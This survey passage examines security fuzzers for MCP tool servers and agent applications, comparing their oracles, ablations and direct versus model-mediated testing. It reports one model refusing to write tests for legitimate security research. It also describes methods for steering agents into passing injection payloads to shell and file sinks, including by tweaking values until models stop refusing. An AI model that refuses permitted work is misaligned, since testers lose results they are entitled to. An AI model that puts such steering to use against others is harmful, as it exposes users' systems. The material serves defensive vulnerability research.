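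| Observations | What evidence the check needs | The files that the server opens |

With this structure, a developer can add tests for a new kind of flaw without writing code for each target. The model can only choose from the existing checks, and ToFu discards any other name the model returns. The checks themselves determine whether a call exposed a flaw, as the next section explains.

ToFu uses the language model twice per tool, once to select checks and once to write seeds. The experiments used GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025. To select checks, the model receives the tool's name, description and schema, along with a one-line description of each available check. It selected three checks per tool on average, with none for 193 tools and a maximum of 27 for a tool that runs Python code.

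Only 27 of the checks in the corpus depend on the model's choice. Another 11 run on every call, and 35 run whenever relevant evidence appears, such as a record that the server opened a file. The remaining check is registered but never used.

Some of the 27 also have a name filter. One version of the path check examines the input and runs only on arguments with path-like or URL-like names. Unless the filter recognises `note`, this check would skip that argument in `read_note` even if the model had understood the description correctly. A second version looks at the files the server opens, so it could still catch the flaw, but only in a Python server, because ToFu cannot record file opens inside JavaScript servers.

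After selection, the model writes the seeds. ToFu gives it sample payloads from a curated collection and the names of the selected checks, and the model fits the payloads into the tool's schema. It produced about 11 seeds per tool, which gave each argument about seven distinct values. Most seeds are meant to satisfy the schema, but ToFu also instructs the model to include a few type errors. If a tool expects a document, the model can call helper programs that create real files in PDF, Word, ZIP and other formats, which it did for 119 tools.

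The ToFu paper applies these steps to a screenshot tool. One of the tool's 12 arguments is a string described as the address of the web page to capture, and the server checks only that the value parses as a URL. From the description, the model selected eight checks, then wrote nine seeds that included internal network addresses, traversal sequences and a local-file address. The server rejected the traversal sequences because they were not URLs, but it accepted the local-file address, and the tool returned an image of a file on the server's disk. The schema allowed that value, and only the word "webpage" in the description implied that the tool should refuse it.

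ToFu writes seeds mechanically if the model's output is still unusable after several attempts. It uses five payloads from the collection for each string argument, seven boundary values for a number, five shapes for an array, and every member of an enum plus one invalid value. Only six tools needed this fallback in the main evaluation, but it also helps measure how much the model adds.

The seeds then go to Atheris, Google's coverage-guided fuzzer for Python. Atheris mutates raw bytes, which would normally cause the problem described at the start of this section. ToFu avoids it by decoding the bytes into arguments according to the schema, including nested fields, so a mutation changes a value inside a valid call. At the reported median speeds, the usual budget of 60 seconds per tool allows roughly 2,600 calls to each tool, with no further use of the language model.

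MCP Server Fuzzer works without code coverage, so it can test remote servers. It groups responses by features such as error type and shape, and uses these groups to decide which inputs to keep. This can steer it towards new behaviour, but only if the behaviour is visible in a response.

### What the seeds and the selection contribute

Ananto and colleagues measured each part's value by removing it and rerunning ToFu on the same 273 servers, with 60 seconds per tool. They stored the model's responses, so removing one stage did not change the other's output. The table counts candidate bugs before manual verification. In a larger set combined from several campaigns, manual review reduced 508 candidates to 253 distinct verified bugs, so the totals below are best used to compare configurations.

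| Configuration | Tools executed | Path traversal | Command injection | Reflected output | All candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system, three runs | 1,495–1,507 | 100–102 | 4 | 189–207 | 430 (mean) |
| Mechanical seeds, model selection | 1,371 | 91 | 2 | 194 | 396 |
| Model seeds, no model selection | 1,501 | 0 | 0 | 237 | 311 |
| Mechanical seeds, no model selection | 1,369 | 0 | 0 | 233 | 293 |
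| No seeds, model selection | 1,258 | 1 | 2 | 122 | 244 |

(Reflected output means that a tool returns dangerous input without escaping it. The last column also includes classes not listed separately.)

Starting without seeds caused the largest loss. The total fell by 43%, and path traversal almost disappeared even though the checks the model selected were still active. A likely reason is that a traversal sequence need not reach any new code, as with the vulnerable `read_note`, so Atheris does not favor a value containing part of `../` over any other string. The sequence has to be in a seed or arise by chance.

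The mechanical seeds, built with a curated payload collection and a simple schema filler, recovered most of that loss, raising the total from 244 to 396. Model-written seeds added another 34 candidates on average. They also let ToFu execute over 120 more tools, probably because the model was better at producing arguments that worked together.

Without model selection, path traversal candidates fell from about 100 to zero. ToFu still sent the traversal sequences in its stored seeds, but this configuration kept only the 11 checks that run on every call, and none of those reports path traversal. The drop therefore shows that ToFu needs a suitable active check to report these candidates. The experiment did not test whether a language model chooses checks better than a simpler rule would, because no configuration selected them by argument name alone.

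Selecting which checks to run on each tool saves human review time rather than computing time. The researchers ran ToFu with all 74 checks enabled on every tool and labelled the reports by hand. Its speed barely changed, at 43.5 calls per second against 43.1 with selection, but the number of reports more than doubled. On the tools that only this run flagged, over 90% of the reports were false.

Some of those false reports may instead come from missing rules. When the model selects an input-side check, it also writes a rule for how that tool should respond to a flagged value. The run with every check enabled had no such rules for the checks the model had not selected. A comparison that kept the rules would show more clearly how much precision comes from choosing the right checks.

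The same run found 13 real bugs that the normal system had missed in five servers. Five were SSRF flaws in one JavaScript server for WordPress. The model had identified the right kind of flaw but selected the version of the check that works only inside Python servers. Ananto and colleagues suggest considering the server's language during selection, which would address this case. The other eight were seven log injections, in which an argument can forge log entries, and one case of reflected output.

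The totals are more reliable than any list of individual findings. The three full runs produced 436, 428 and 427 candidates, but only 342 appeared in all three, even though the model's responses were identical each time. Each reduced configuration ran only once. The total of 396 with mechanical seeds is well below the range of the full runs, but the change from four command injection candidates to two is too small to support a conclusion.

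## Deciding whether a call exposed a flaw

After sending `../private.txt`, a fuzzer has to determine whether `read_note` mishandled the path. Both vulnerable handlers return an ordinary result when attacked, while a harmless request for a missing note raises an exception. A fuzzer that reported only crashes and exceptions would flag the harmless request and miss both flaws.

The alternative oracles differ mainly in the access they need. Some use only the server's replies, some need a file or a network listener that the tester has set up, and some need code running inside the server's process.

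### Signals in the reply

The simplest oracle looks for the output of an injected command. If the vulnerable `convert_file` receives `report.odt; echo injected`, its reply contains the converted document followed by `injected`. But the word alone is weak evidence, because many programs quote bad input in their error messages. If the repaired handler passed on the converter's errors, its reply might be "cannot open report.odt; echo injected", which contains the word even though no shell ran. The fuzzer has to distinguish a reply that quotes the payload from one that contains the command's output but not the payload.

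Corvus, the scanner Padilla ran against internet-facing servers, accepts the payload string in the output as one confirmation of injection. As worded, this criterion would also accept an error message that quotes the payload.

Error text can be better evidence if it comes from the right program. A shell error about an unmatched quotation mark suggests that the value reached the shell unescaped, whereas a general failure is much weaker evidence. *Toss a Fault to Your Witcher* (Trickel et al., 2023) describes web scanners that treat an HTTP 500 status as a sign of SQL injection, the database counterpart of command injection, but an ordinary bug can produce the same status. Relying on errors also misses flaws when the server hides them, as the lower-level `Server` class in the Python SDK does by sending one generic message for every exception.

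A third signal is the size of the reply. Corvus puts traversal sequences in pagination cursors and counts any reply that differs in length from the reply to an empty cursor as a positive signal. But a server that correctly rejects the cursor would probably also send a reply of a different length. A change in size is more convincing when the tester can predict it. When Corvus injected an always-true condition into one document search tool, the reply became much larger than the baseline, as expected if the database had returned every row.

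Some injected commands produce no output in the reply. To detect these "blind" injections, the API scanner described in GitLab's *OS command injection* sends a payload that makes the shell wait, then looks for a delay in the response. A busy server can cause a false alarm, and a handler that runs the command in the background can hide a real flaw. But the tester chooses the length of the wait, so a response time that changes with it is hard to explain any other way.

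### Confidence scores and an 11.9-second reply

Corvus works without access to the servers' code and gives each finding a confidence score from 0 to 100:

| Score | Signal |
|---|---|
| 85–100 | Direct confirmation that code ran |
| 71–84 | A large timing difference or other strong behavioural evidence |
| 40–70 | A moderate timing difference |
| 1–39 | A match on words or patterns alone |

The machine-readable report omits findings that score below 40, and a score of 70 or more leads to manual review. Padilla describes the thresholds as empirical heuristics, so a score of 80 does not mean the finding has an 80% chance of being real.

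In one published case, Corvus tested a tool that fetched web pages from any address. It gave the tool the address of Amazon's cloud metadata service, which supplies a cloud machine with its configuration and sometimes with credentials. The reply took 11.9 seconds, compared with 0.3 seconds for an unroutable address. From this difference, Padilla concludes that the server could reach the metadata service and, by implication, that its credentials were accessible.

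The timing doesn't establish that the server reached the metadata service. A metadata service normally answers its own machine quickly. A wait of many seconds is typical of a connection attempt that gets no answer and eventually times out, for example because a firewall discards the packets. An unroutable address can fail at once because the operating system has nowhere to send the packets. Both response times therefore fit a server that tried to contact the metadata service and never reached it, but they would also fit a slow, successful request.

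Either way, the difference suggests that the tool tried the address instead of refusing it. That is itself a weakness, and the repair restricted the tool to approved domains. Repeating the measurement would not show whether the metadata service had answered, because timeouts repeat too. Text from the service would show that it had, and under Corvus's rule such text counts as an alternative confirmation, but Padilla reports retrieving none.

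The baseline is also uncertain. Padilla describes the 0.3-second calls as "benign requests" in the ethics discussion, which could mean successful fetches of normal pages. If so, 0.3 seconds is how long the tool takes when it gets an answer, and a timeout is an even more plausible explanation for the 11.9 seconds. The case also cannot independently support Corvus's threshold of a five-second difference, because Padilla cites the same measurement in explaining how the threshold was calibrated.

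### Planted files and callbacks

A tester who controls the server's machine can get much stronger evidence by planting a file. For `read_note`, the tester puts a random string in `/srv/private.txt`, sends `../private.txt`, and searches the reply for the string. If the string appears, the server almost certainly read the file. This test works for a server written in any programming language and needs no access to its code.

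Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *My Credentials, Please*, built this kind of oracle into MCP-FSD, a system that tests local MCP servers with fake credentials. A language model first drafts a policy stating which files a tool should be able to reach, based on the launch settings, the schema and the description. MCP-FSD extends the policy to cover files that the source code shows the tool needs. It then plants a fake credential outside the permitted area and a harmless marker file inside it, and makes three tests:

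1. It sends the hostile call without a sandbox, and the reply must contain the fake credential.
2. It sends a harmless call inside a sandbox that enforces the policy, and the tool must work normally.
3. It repeats the hostile call inside the sandbox, and the credential must not appear.

MCP-FSD confirmed 150 cases, 136 of them by an exact match with the planted string. It confirmed the other 14 from evidence such as a written file or a change in the form of the reply.

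The sandboxed tests show that the policy permits at least one normal use and blocks the hostile one, but not that the policy is right. If the model wrongly decided that `read_note` should reach only `/srv/notes/drafts`, and MCP-FSD planted the credential in `/srv/notes`, a legitimate read would pass all three tests and count as a confirmed flaw. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure how accurate the inferred policies were.

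The search for the planted string also misses files whose contents come back in another form. It would miss a tool that returns only a line count, and the screenshot tool that ToFu tested, which returned a local file as an image. Sometimes the contents arrive only after another call. In Anthropic's Git server, one tool could stage a file from outside the repository but returned none of its text, and a second tool then displayed the contents as a staged change. MCP-FSD caught this because it tested the two calls as a sequence.

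Unauthorised writes need a different check because the tool's reply may contain nothing unusual. In one case study, Huang and colleagues looked for a new file outside the tool's storage folder. The file appeared when the tool ran normally, but the operating system blocked the write when the tool ran in the sandbox.

For network requests, a tester can use a callback in place of a planted file. The tester gives the tool a listener's address that includes a unique identifier, and a request containing that identifier shows that the value caused a connection. Corvus directs tools to a listener of this kind, although its stated rule for automatic confirmation uses only timing and reply content. A firewall that blocks outgoing traffic can stop the callback. A container without network access, which the mcpfuzz documentation recommends for safety, also stops it unless the listener runs inside the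 container.

### Hooks on sinks, from web fuzzing to tool servers

If a tester can change the server's environment, the fuzzer can directly check what reached the shell or the file system. Researchers developed several ways to do this for other software before MCP existed.

Witcher, by Trickel and colleagues, is a coverage-guided fuzzer for web applications that turns injection errors into crashes. They changed three lines of dash, a small shell that many Linux systems use by default, so that a syntax error causes a segmentation fault, which an ordinary fuzzer can detect. They reasoned that if user input can break a command's syntax, the application probably failed to escape that input. Witcher also turns syntax errors that a database reports into crashes.

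This oracle detects only payloads that cause a shell syntax error. A stray quotation mark sent to the vulnerable `convert_file` would trigger it, but `report.odt; echo injected` would not, because the shell receives two valid commands. Random mutations easily produce broken syntax, so the approach fits a mutating fuzzer. However, a syntax error doesn't guarantee an exploitable flaw. Trickel and colleagues give the example of an unescaped field that accepts only one character. Their modified shell also misses commands that a program starts without a shell, as Node's `spawn` does by default, and it can't detect path traversal, which produces no syntax error.

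Atropos, a fuzzer for PHP applications, covers more kinds of flaw. It has eight oracles, including ones for command execution and for reading and writing arbitrary files (Güler, Schumilo and colleagues, 2024). Atropos runs the application in a virtual machine and restores a snapshot between inputs, so an input that deletes a file planted for an oracle doesn't spoil later tests.

Jazzer, a fuzzer for Java and related languages, has a much simpler rule for network access. According to Code Intelligence's *Class BugDetectors*, it reports every attempted connection unless the tester has allowed it. This suits a library that has no reason to use the network, but a web-fetching tool would trigger a report on every normal call until the tester listed the permitted destinations. OSS-Fuzz, Google's service for continuously fuzzing open-source software, uses Jazzer on Java projects. Jazzer's list of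 findings includes a remote code execution flaw in the database hsqldb.

For JavaScript, Vitiate's *Detectors Reference* describes hooks on all the Node functions that start other programs. The fuzzer reports command injection if a marker string appears in the command or its arguments. By that rule, it would also report a JavaScript version of the repaired `convert_file`, which passes the marker safely as a single argument.

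*VIPER-MCP*, by Sun and colleagues, hooks sinks in both Python and JavaScript tool servers. Each hook records the arguments and whether attacker-controlled input reached the sink. A language model then judges how far the attack got. During the search, attacker-controlled data reaching the sink counts as a hit, even if something in the test environment prevents the final effect. For the vulnerabilities they published, Sun and colleagues also required an observable effect. The stricter standard makes sense because safe handlers also pass user input to sinks. For example, the repaired `read_note` passes the user's file name to `open` after checking where it leads.

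### ToFu's two oracles

ToFu can both record operations at the sink and judge a tool by the inputs it accepts. Its first oracle, runtime introspection, works for Python servers that run inside the fuzzer's own process. Hooks called tracers record calls to functions such as `open`, and a check then evaluates the record. Ananto and colleagues write this, in slightly simplified notation, as:

```text
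O(τ(T, x, I)) = 1  if the recorded events violate the property
                0  otherwise
```

Here `T` is the tool, `x` is the input, `I` is the instrumentation the check needs, `τ` is the resulting record of events, and `O` is the verdict.

When the vulnerable `read_note` receives `../private.txt`, the path-containment check works as follows:

1. The tracer on `open` records the path `/srv/notes/../private.txt`.
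2. The check resolves this to `/srv/private.txt`. It resolves the workspace to `/srv/notes` in the same way, following any symbolic links.
3. It computes the route from the workspace to the file, which is `../private.txt`.
4. The route begins by leaving the workspace, so the check reports a violation.

For `todo.txt`, the route is `todo.txt`, so there is nothing to report. The calculation also handles `/srv/notes-old` correctly, which a plain comparison of text prefixes would not. Because the tracer records the attempt to open a file, the check works even if `private.txt` doesn't exist and the tool returns an error.

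The result depends on the workspace path the tester configures. If the tester entered `/srv` by mistake, the check would accept `/srv/private.txt`. The check could also raise a false alarm if a tool opened its own settings file outside the workspace.

The second oracle needs no access to the server's internals, although it can use recorded side effects if they are available:

```text
V(x) ∧ ¬Reject(T(x), E)
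```

`V(x)` means that a check classifies the input `x` as hostile. `Reject(T(x), E)` means that the tool's response `T(x)` and any recorded side effects `E` indicate that it rejected the input. ToFu reports a violation when a tool accepts an input it should have rejected.

Tools with different purposes should refuse different inputs, so the language model that selects the checks also writes a rule for each input-side check. The rule can require an error, let the tool return a listed harmless value such as an empty list, or let the tool accept the input, which turns the check off for that tool. The model never judges an execution, but the rule it writes can still determine the outcome, because the same reply is a violation if the rule requires an error and acceptable if the rule lets the tool accept the input.

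The two oracles can disagree. The table shows what each would report for the vulnerable `read_note`, assuming that the input-side check covers the `note` argument and that its rule requires an error:

| Value of `note` | File opened | Trace check | Acceptance check |
|---|---|---|---|
| `todo.txt` | `/srv/notes/todo.txt` | No violation | No violation |
| `../private.txt` | `/srv/private.txt` | Violation | Violation |
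| `drafts/../todo.txt` | `/srv/notes/todo.txt` | No violation | Violation |
| `link.txt`, a symbolic link to the private file | `/srv/private.txt` | Violation | No violation |

The acceptance check flags `drafts/../todo.txt` because it contains a traversal sequence, even though the path resolves inside the workspace. The repaired `read_note` would correctly accept this value too, so the check would report a flaw in a safe handler. The check misses `link.txt` because nothing in the name looks suspicious.

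The acceptance check can also be wrong because of how a tool reports failure. Some tools refuse a request by returning a sentence such as "path not allowed" as an ordinary result, and ToFu may count that as acceptance unless the rule lists the reply as harmless. The opposite error occurs when the vulnerable `read_note` receives a traversal path to a file that doesn't exist. `open` raises an error, which looks like a rejection even though the handler never checked the path.

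### How much each oracle contributed

Of ToFu's 508 candidates, 326 were based on an observed dangerous operation or on hostile text returned unescaped in the output. The other 182 were based on acceptance alone. These counts precede manual review, which dismissed 103 candidates as not vulnerable. Ananto and colleagues do not report how many of those 103 came from each group.

Some of the 326 were not observed at a sink, because unescaped text is visible in the reply. Such text accounted for 207 of the 436 candidates in the first full run of the ablation experiment. Path traversal reports depended far more on whether the tool accepted the input. In that run, the input-side check determined the classification of all 100 path traversal candidates, while the traced version of the check fired on only six tools. Most of these reports therefore established only that a tool had accepted a suspicious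 path, and a person still had to find out which file it opened.

Ananto and colleagues also recounted the candidates from that run with parts of the oracle removed:

| Configuration | All | Python | JavaScript |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full oracle | 436 | 169 | 267 |
| Tracers only | 87 | 86 | 1 |
| No tracers | 373 | 107 | 266 |
| No tracers, and acceptance not required | 450 | 132 | 318 |

Without its tracers, ToFu lost 62 Python candidates, or 37% of the Python total, but only one JavaScript candidate. ToFu has no JavaScript tracers, and the one JavaScript candidate it lost came from a search for credentials in the output. If the full oracle is the union of the two methods, as its definition implies, both methods flagged 24 of the Python candidates. *VIPER-MCP* and Vitiate hook sinks in JavaScript, so the lack of JavaScript tracers is a limit of ToFu's implementation, not of the language.

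The last two rows show the effect of the acceptance requirement alone. Removing it adds 77 candidates, 52 of them in JavaScript. These would be cases where a hostile value reached a tool that then returned an error or an approved fallback. Many are probably correct rejections, but some could be handlers that did the damage before failing. The counts, which again precede manual review, don't distinguish the two.

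### Tools that are meant to run code

An oracle can confirm that a command ran without settling whether the call exposed a flaw. Ananto and colleagues ran *VIPER-MCP* on their own set of 273 servers, where its agent confirmed 11 exploits. Four were on servers where ToFu reported nothing, and all four involved tools that execute code or commands supplied by the caller. One runs AppleScript, the automation language of macOS. The agent sent it a script that read a system file, and *VIPER-MCP*'s model-based judge classified this as an exploit. ToFu made more than 2,000 successful calls to the same tool without raising an alert, because none of its selected checks flagged a script as hostile when the argument was meant for scripts.

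Sun and colleagues would presumably agree with ToFu here, since they exclude such tools from their count. The rerun suggests that their automated judge doesn't reliably apply that exclusion, although the developers of a competing system ran the test.

ToFu depends on human judgement in such cases too. A tool that runs Python code set off up to 1,814 alerts in a single run, which ToFu reduced to one candidate. During manual review, the researchers read the code to learn what each server was for, so that they would not report intended script execution as a flaw. Even so, both systems reported command injection in `mcp-server-commands`, whose name suggests that it is meant to run commands. A code audit by the language model Claude Sonnet 5 flagged nothing in that server.

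A tool designed to run commands can still have an injection flaw if an input can get around a stated limit. For example, a tool described as running only `ls` in a chosen folder has this flaw if a semicolon in the folder name starts another command. ToFu checks for one version of this problem, in which an input evades a list of blocked commands.

Padilla treats command tools as an access problem. Corvus counted 687 tools that required no authentication and whose names or descriptions indicated that they could run shell commands. An attacker who can call such a tool over the internet does not need an injection flaw.

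These disagreements are about what each tool was meant to be allowed to do, and the evidence for that varies in quality. Huang and colleagues count launch settings, documented workspace folders and existing path checks as strong evidence of an intended limit. They treat a constant that names a base folder as weaker evidence, and a tool's name or the working directory of a command it starts as weaker still. By this standard, a tester has good grounds for reporting that `read_note` can read outside the workspace folder, because the tool's description mentions that folder. The vulnerable `convert_file` sets the workspace as its working directory, which is weak evidence of which files the developer meant it to convert.

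## Testing through a language model instead of calling the tool directly

ToFu, mcpfuzz and MCP Server Fuzzer use direct testing, sending tool calls straight to the server without a language model choosing them. This can show that a handler is unsafe. In model-mediated testing, the tester prompts an agent connected to the server and watches which tool calls it makes, which can show that someone could get an agent to trigger the flaw.

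Suppose a tester is checking the vulnerable `convert_file` for command injection. A direct test sends `report.odt; echo injected` as `source`, and the handler receives exactly that string. In a test through a model, the tester has to ask an agent to convert a file with this name. The agent might call `read_note` instead, shorten the name to `report.odt` because the rest looks like a mistake, or decline the request. In all three cases, the handler is still vulnerable but the test doesn't reveal it.

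### What each approach can miss

Direct testing is much faster. ToFu made about 43 calls a second, whereas an agent needs at least one response from a model before it can call anything. ToFu also needed only two model calls per tool. When Ananto and colleagues compared systems on their 273 servers, *VIPER-MCP* made 39,982 model calls in total, and ToolFuzz, which also tests through a model, made 21,614.

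A direct call is also easy to repeat, since the tester can resend the recorded message. An agent may behave differently the next time. Ananto and colleagues found that *VIPER-MCP*'s agent made different choices between runs even at temperature 0, the setting that makes a model's output most predictable.

Direct testing may report flaws that no agent would ever reach. If a server's only client is an agent that always removes semicolons from file names, the flaw in `convert_file` is real but hard to exploit. A maintainer with dozens of reports has good reason to ask which ones an attacker could use, and a complete route from a prompt to a sink shows that the flaw is exploitable through at least one agent.

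Such routes are hard to find because models often alter hostile values. *VIPER-MCP*, by Sun and colleagues, reports that agents escaped special characters, converted values to the expected type and replaced odd-looking strings with ordinary ones. These changes give the server some accidental protection, but they also hide flaws from the tester.

The comparison by Ananto and colleagues suggests how often this happens. *VIPER-MCP*'s source-code analysis flagged 48 of the 273 servers, and its agent then confirmed an exploit on 11. Some of the alerts on the other 37 may have been false. But on 29 of those 37 servers, ToFu had found at least one bug that survived manual review, although not always the one *VIPER-MCP* flagged. On directus-mcp, both systems identified the same weakness, which let a caller choose the address the server contacts. *VIPER-MCP* failed to confirm it because its agent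 supplied the address of a harmless public page.

### How *VIPER-MCP* leads an agent to a sink

*VIPER-MCP*, published in May 2026, uses the server's source code to choose its targets before it writes any prompts. It starts with static analysis, which examines code without running it. The analysis treats every tool argument as untrusted and follows it through assignments and function calls. It raises an alert if the value can reach a sink without passing a recognised safeguard, such as shell escaping or path resolution. The list of sinks covers command injection, path traversal and SSRF, with 93 functions for JavaScript and TypeScript and 274 for Python. In the vulnerable `convert_file`, the analysis would follow `source` into the string `command` and then into `subprocess.run`.

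An alert of this kind gives a file and a line number, but an agent chooses tools by name. *VIPER-MCP* therefore lists every function in the program with its first and last lines, and finds the smallest function that contains the start of the suspicious path. It also checks the data flow a second time. If several tools could lead to the same sink, it tries each separately.

*VIPER-MCP* then starts the server with hooks on the sinks named in the alerts and connects an agent to it. A language model writes four prompts for each target, and the agent runs all of them. A language model also gives each attempt two scores from 0 to 10. One measures whether the agent called the intended tool, and the other measures how far the test value travelled towards the sink. For `convert_file`, the scoring might work like this:

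| What the agent did | Tool score | Value score | What to change next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Called `read_note` | Low | Low | The request |
| Called `convert_file` with `report.odt` | High | Low | The test value |
| Called `convert_file` with `report.odt; echo injected`, which reached the shell | High | High | Nothing, since the flaw is confirmed |

Sun and colleagues separate the two kinds of failure because fixing one can make the other worse. Rewriting the whole request so that the agent picks the right tool may corrupt a value that was already arriving intact. When the agent already picks the right tool, *VIPER-MCP* keeps the task the same and changes only the value or a small detail of the argument.

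To choose which prompt to build on next, it calculates a priority:

```text
priority = tool score + value score − penalties
```

The penalties grow by 0.5 each time *VIPER-MCP* selects the same prompt or the same target, so that one promising attempt doesn't use up the whole budget.

### What its parts and its models contribute

Sun and colleagues tested the full system and three reduced versions on 130 servers with known flaws:

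| Configuration | Servers on which it triggered a flaw |
|---|---|
| Full system | 120 |
| No mapping from alerts to tools | 85 |
| Next prompt chosen at random instead of by score | 77 |
| One method of revision for both kinds of failure | 86 |

The paper labels the third configuration "w/o Prompt Evolution", but that version still wrote and ran new prompts in every round. The drop to 77 therefore measures the value of the scores, which the system uses to choose which near misses to pursue. The difference between 85 and 86 is too small to rank the other two parts.

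More than half of the 130 servers are in the test set because *VIPER-MCP* had found their flaws. This favours the full system over both its reduced versions and its competitors, so each part may contribute less than measured.

The choice of language model made at least as much difference. In a separate experiment on the same servers, the researchers tried five models in two roles. One model acted as the agent, while another wrote, revised and scored the prompts. The table shows the results for each model in the second role, as a range across the five agents:

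| Model that wrote and scored the prompts | Servers on which it triggered a flaw |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 83–88 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 70–80 |
| GLM-4-32B | 71–75 |
| Qwen3-235B | 20–29 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0–2 |

Sun and colleagues attribute the last row to Claude Haiku 4.5 refusing to write the tests. When it served as the agent and GPT-5.4-mini wrote the prompts, the system triggered flaws on 83 servers. A tester whose model refuses to write tests could thus find almost no flaws in a set of servers that are all vulnerable.

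The choice of agent mattered much less, as the narrow ranges show. Model size had a larger effect. The system triggered flaws on 120 servers with GPT-5.4 in both roles, but on only 84 with the smaller GPT-5.4-mini. Removing one of the system's parts caused a similar loss. Stronger models have come out since, so the absolute numbers would probably be different today.

*VIPER-MCP* took an average of 926 seconds (about 15 minutes) per server on a random sample of 500 servers. Static analysis took 83 seconds, and writing prompts and running the agent took nearly all the rest. Over 90% of the servers took less than half an hour. This is practical for scanning many servers, but ToFu could make roughly 40,000 direct calls in 926 seconds.

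### AgentFuzz and the testing of whole agents

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Make Agent Defeat Agent*, had already used prompts to search for flaws in complete agent applications. These applications run their tools in the same program as the agent, so there is no separate tool server to call. The fuzzer, AgentFuzz, sends prompts through the application's web interface.

AgentFuzz starts at each sink and traces the code backwards to find the functions that lead there. Python programs often choose which function to call at runtime, which breaks this trace, so AgentFuzz also uses the names of the classes and methods it has found. A language model writes the first prompt from these names. A method called `convert_document`, for instance, suggests that a user would have to ask for a document to be converted.

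The fuzzer then ranks its prompts with this formula:

```text
score = 0.5 × semantic score + 0.5 × (1 / distance to sink) − penalties
```

The semantic score is a language model's rating, from 0 to 10, of how closely the code that ran matches the code that leads to the sink. The distance counts steps through the program. The model's rating dominates the ranking because the semantic term can contribute 5 points, while the distance term contributes at most 0.5 at a distance of one step or more.

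AgentFuzz also revises prompts in two ways. If the agent used the wrong component, a language model rewrites the request. If a condition in the code blocked the value, AgentFuzz uses a constraint solver to find a value that satisfies the condition. For example, if `convert_file` started the converter only for names ending in `.odt`, AgentFuzz would record this condition during a run, solve for a suitable name, and insert it into the part of the prompt that had supplied the argument. *VIPER-MCP* uses a language model for this kind of adjustment.

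Liu and colleagues ran AgentFuzz on 20 popular open-source applications containing 828 calls to sinks, with a limit of five minutes per call. The tool reported 34 flaws in 14 applications, and manual review confirmed all of them. The experiment took 69 CPU hours, about two per flaw.

AgentFuzz found only 19 of the flaws when it started with stock prompts from existing scanners instead of its own first prompts. It found 26 when it selected prompts at random and 27 when it ranked them by distance alone. It found 25 without revising any prompts, so the first prompts were enough for nearly three-quarters of the flaws.

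To look for flaws that AgentFuzz had missed, the researchers reviewed 83 of the almost 800 sink calls it had not reported. Users could not influence 78 of the 83, and input checks protected another four. The last was a real flaw, in which the application stores the hostile value and passes it to the sink only during a later message. One flaw in 83 would be consistent with about ten missed flaws in total, but an estimate based on a single case is very rough.

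The study also found that exploiting a flaw can be harder than triggering it. AgentFuzz uses harmless test values, such as code that prints a number, and a model may pass these on but refuse a damaging one. Liu and colleagues therefore retested each flaw with a harmful value. They exploited all 34, but in 14 cases they first had to overcome restrictions from the model or its instructions. A test through a model that gets `echo injected` to the shell is therefore good evidence of a flaw, but the same agent might still refuse to pass on a harmful command.

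AgentDoS, a later fuzzer with a similar design, searches for prompts that make an agent exhaust its resources. *Autonomy Comes with Costs* reports 36 resource-exhaustion flaws in 16 of 20 agents.

### ToolFuzz and errors in documentation

*ToolFuzz* (Milev, Balunović and colleagues, 2025) uses model-mediated testing for a different purpose, to check whether a tool's documentation lets an agent use the tool correctly. A language model writes realistic user requests from the documentation. ToolFuzz gives these requests to an agent and reports runtime errors and answers that a language model judges to be wrong.

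In tests on 32 tools from the LangChain agent framework and 35 custom tools, ToolFuzz found over 20 times as many documentation-related failures as prompt-engineering baselines, according to *PALADIN* (2025), a paper on helping agents recover from failed tool calls.

On the 273 servers that Ananto and colleagues tested, ToolFuzz reported failures in 237 tools on 92 servers. ToFu found verified bugs on 56 of those 92 servers, but ToolFuzz did not necessarily find the same bugs. A reported failure may not be a bug, since a tool that raises an error for a missing file may be working correctly. Ananto and colleagues did not check the reports of wrong answers by hand, and they cite a finding by ToolFuzz's developers that 46% of such reports are false.

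ToolFuzz was also at a disadvantage in this comparison. It normally chooses argument values by tracing how the tool's code uses each argument. An MCP server runs in a separate process, so ToolFuzz could not trace its code and had to choose values by type alone.

### Flaws that span several tools

An agent can pass a hostile value from one tool to another. Suppose the notes server had a third tool, `list_notes`, that returned the names of all files in the workspace. An attacker who could add a file named `report.odt; echo injected` would not need to message the agent. If the user asked the agent to convert every note, the agent might list the files and pass this name to the vulnerable `convert_file`.

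*ChainFuzzer* (Wu, Nan and colleagues, 2026) searches for such multi-tool flaws in agent applications. It first finds tools whose inputs can reach a sink, then works backwards to the tools that could supply those inputs. It links two tools if the output of one fits an argument of the other, or if one stores data in a file or database that the other can read. A language model discards combinations that no sensible task would require.

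In 20 applications with 998 tools, ChainFuzzer identified 199 tools with reachable sinks and 2,388 possible chains. The researchers checked 200 chains by hand and found that every link was correct in 183 of them.

The next problem is getting an agent to call the tools in the intended order. ChainFuzzer runs a prompt, compares the agent's calls with the planned chain, and revises the prompt where they differ. In a sample of 200 chains, the agent completed the chain in 27% of runs with the initial prompts and 95% with the revised ones. ChainFuzzer accepts a prompt only after five successful runs in a row, and 2,213 chains met this standard.

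Finally, ChainFuzzer introduces a hostile value, either in the prompt or in outside content that a tool reads. The agent's model, GPT-5.1, often blocked it. The researchers took 100 flaws that ChainFuzzer had already confirmed and tried each one five times with the original test value. Only 18% of the attempts succeeded, and only 10% for command injection. When ChainFuzzer varied the values, the success rate rose to 89%. The 89% is probably too high for flaws in general, because the sample included only flaws that the full system had triggered. Still, given the low initial rates, a tester who makes only a few attempts could easily miss a real flaw.

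ChainFuzzer confirmed 365 flaws in 19 applications, taking about 3.4 hours per application. It found 96 flaws without revising prompts, 132 without varying test values, and 63 without searching for chains. The number of flaws that involve a single tool is also 63.

The other 302 flaws, or 83%, required several tools. Wu and colleagues conclude that testing one tool at a time would miss most of the risk. This is convincing for the routes an attacker could take, but less so for unsafe handlers. ChainFuzzer looks for final tools whose own inputs can influence a sink, so a direct fuzzer could often send the hostile value to that tool itself. In the example above, a direct test of `convert_file` would find the flaw without calling `list_notes`. Direct tests of single tools do miss flaws when the last tool reads the hostile value from a file or database record that an earlier call must create.

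The number of separate coding errors is probably also below 365. Each chain ends in one of the 199 tools with reachable sinks, so some findings must share a final tool, and one fix might remove several of them.

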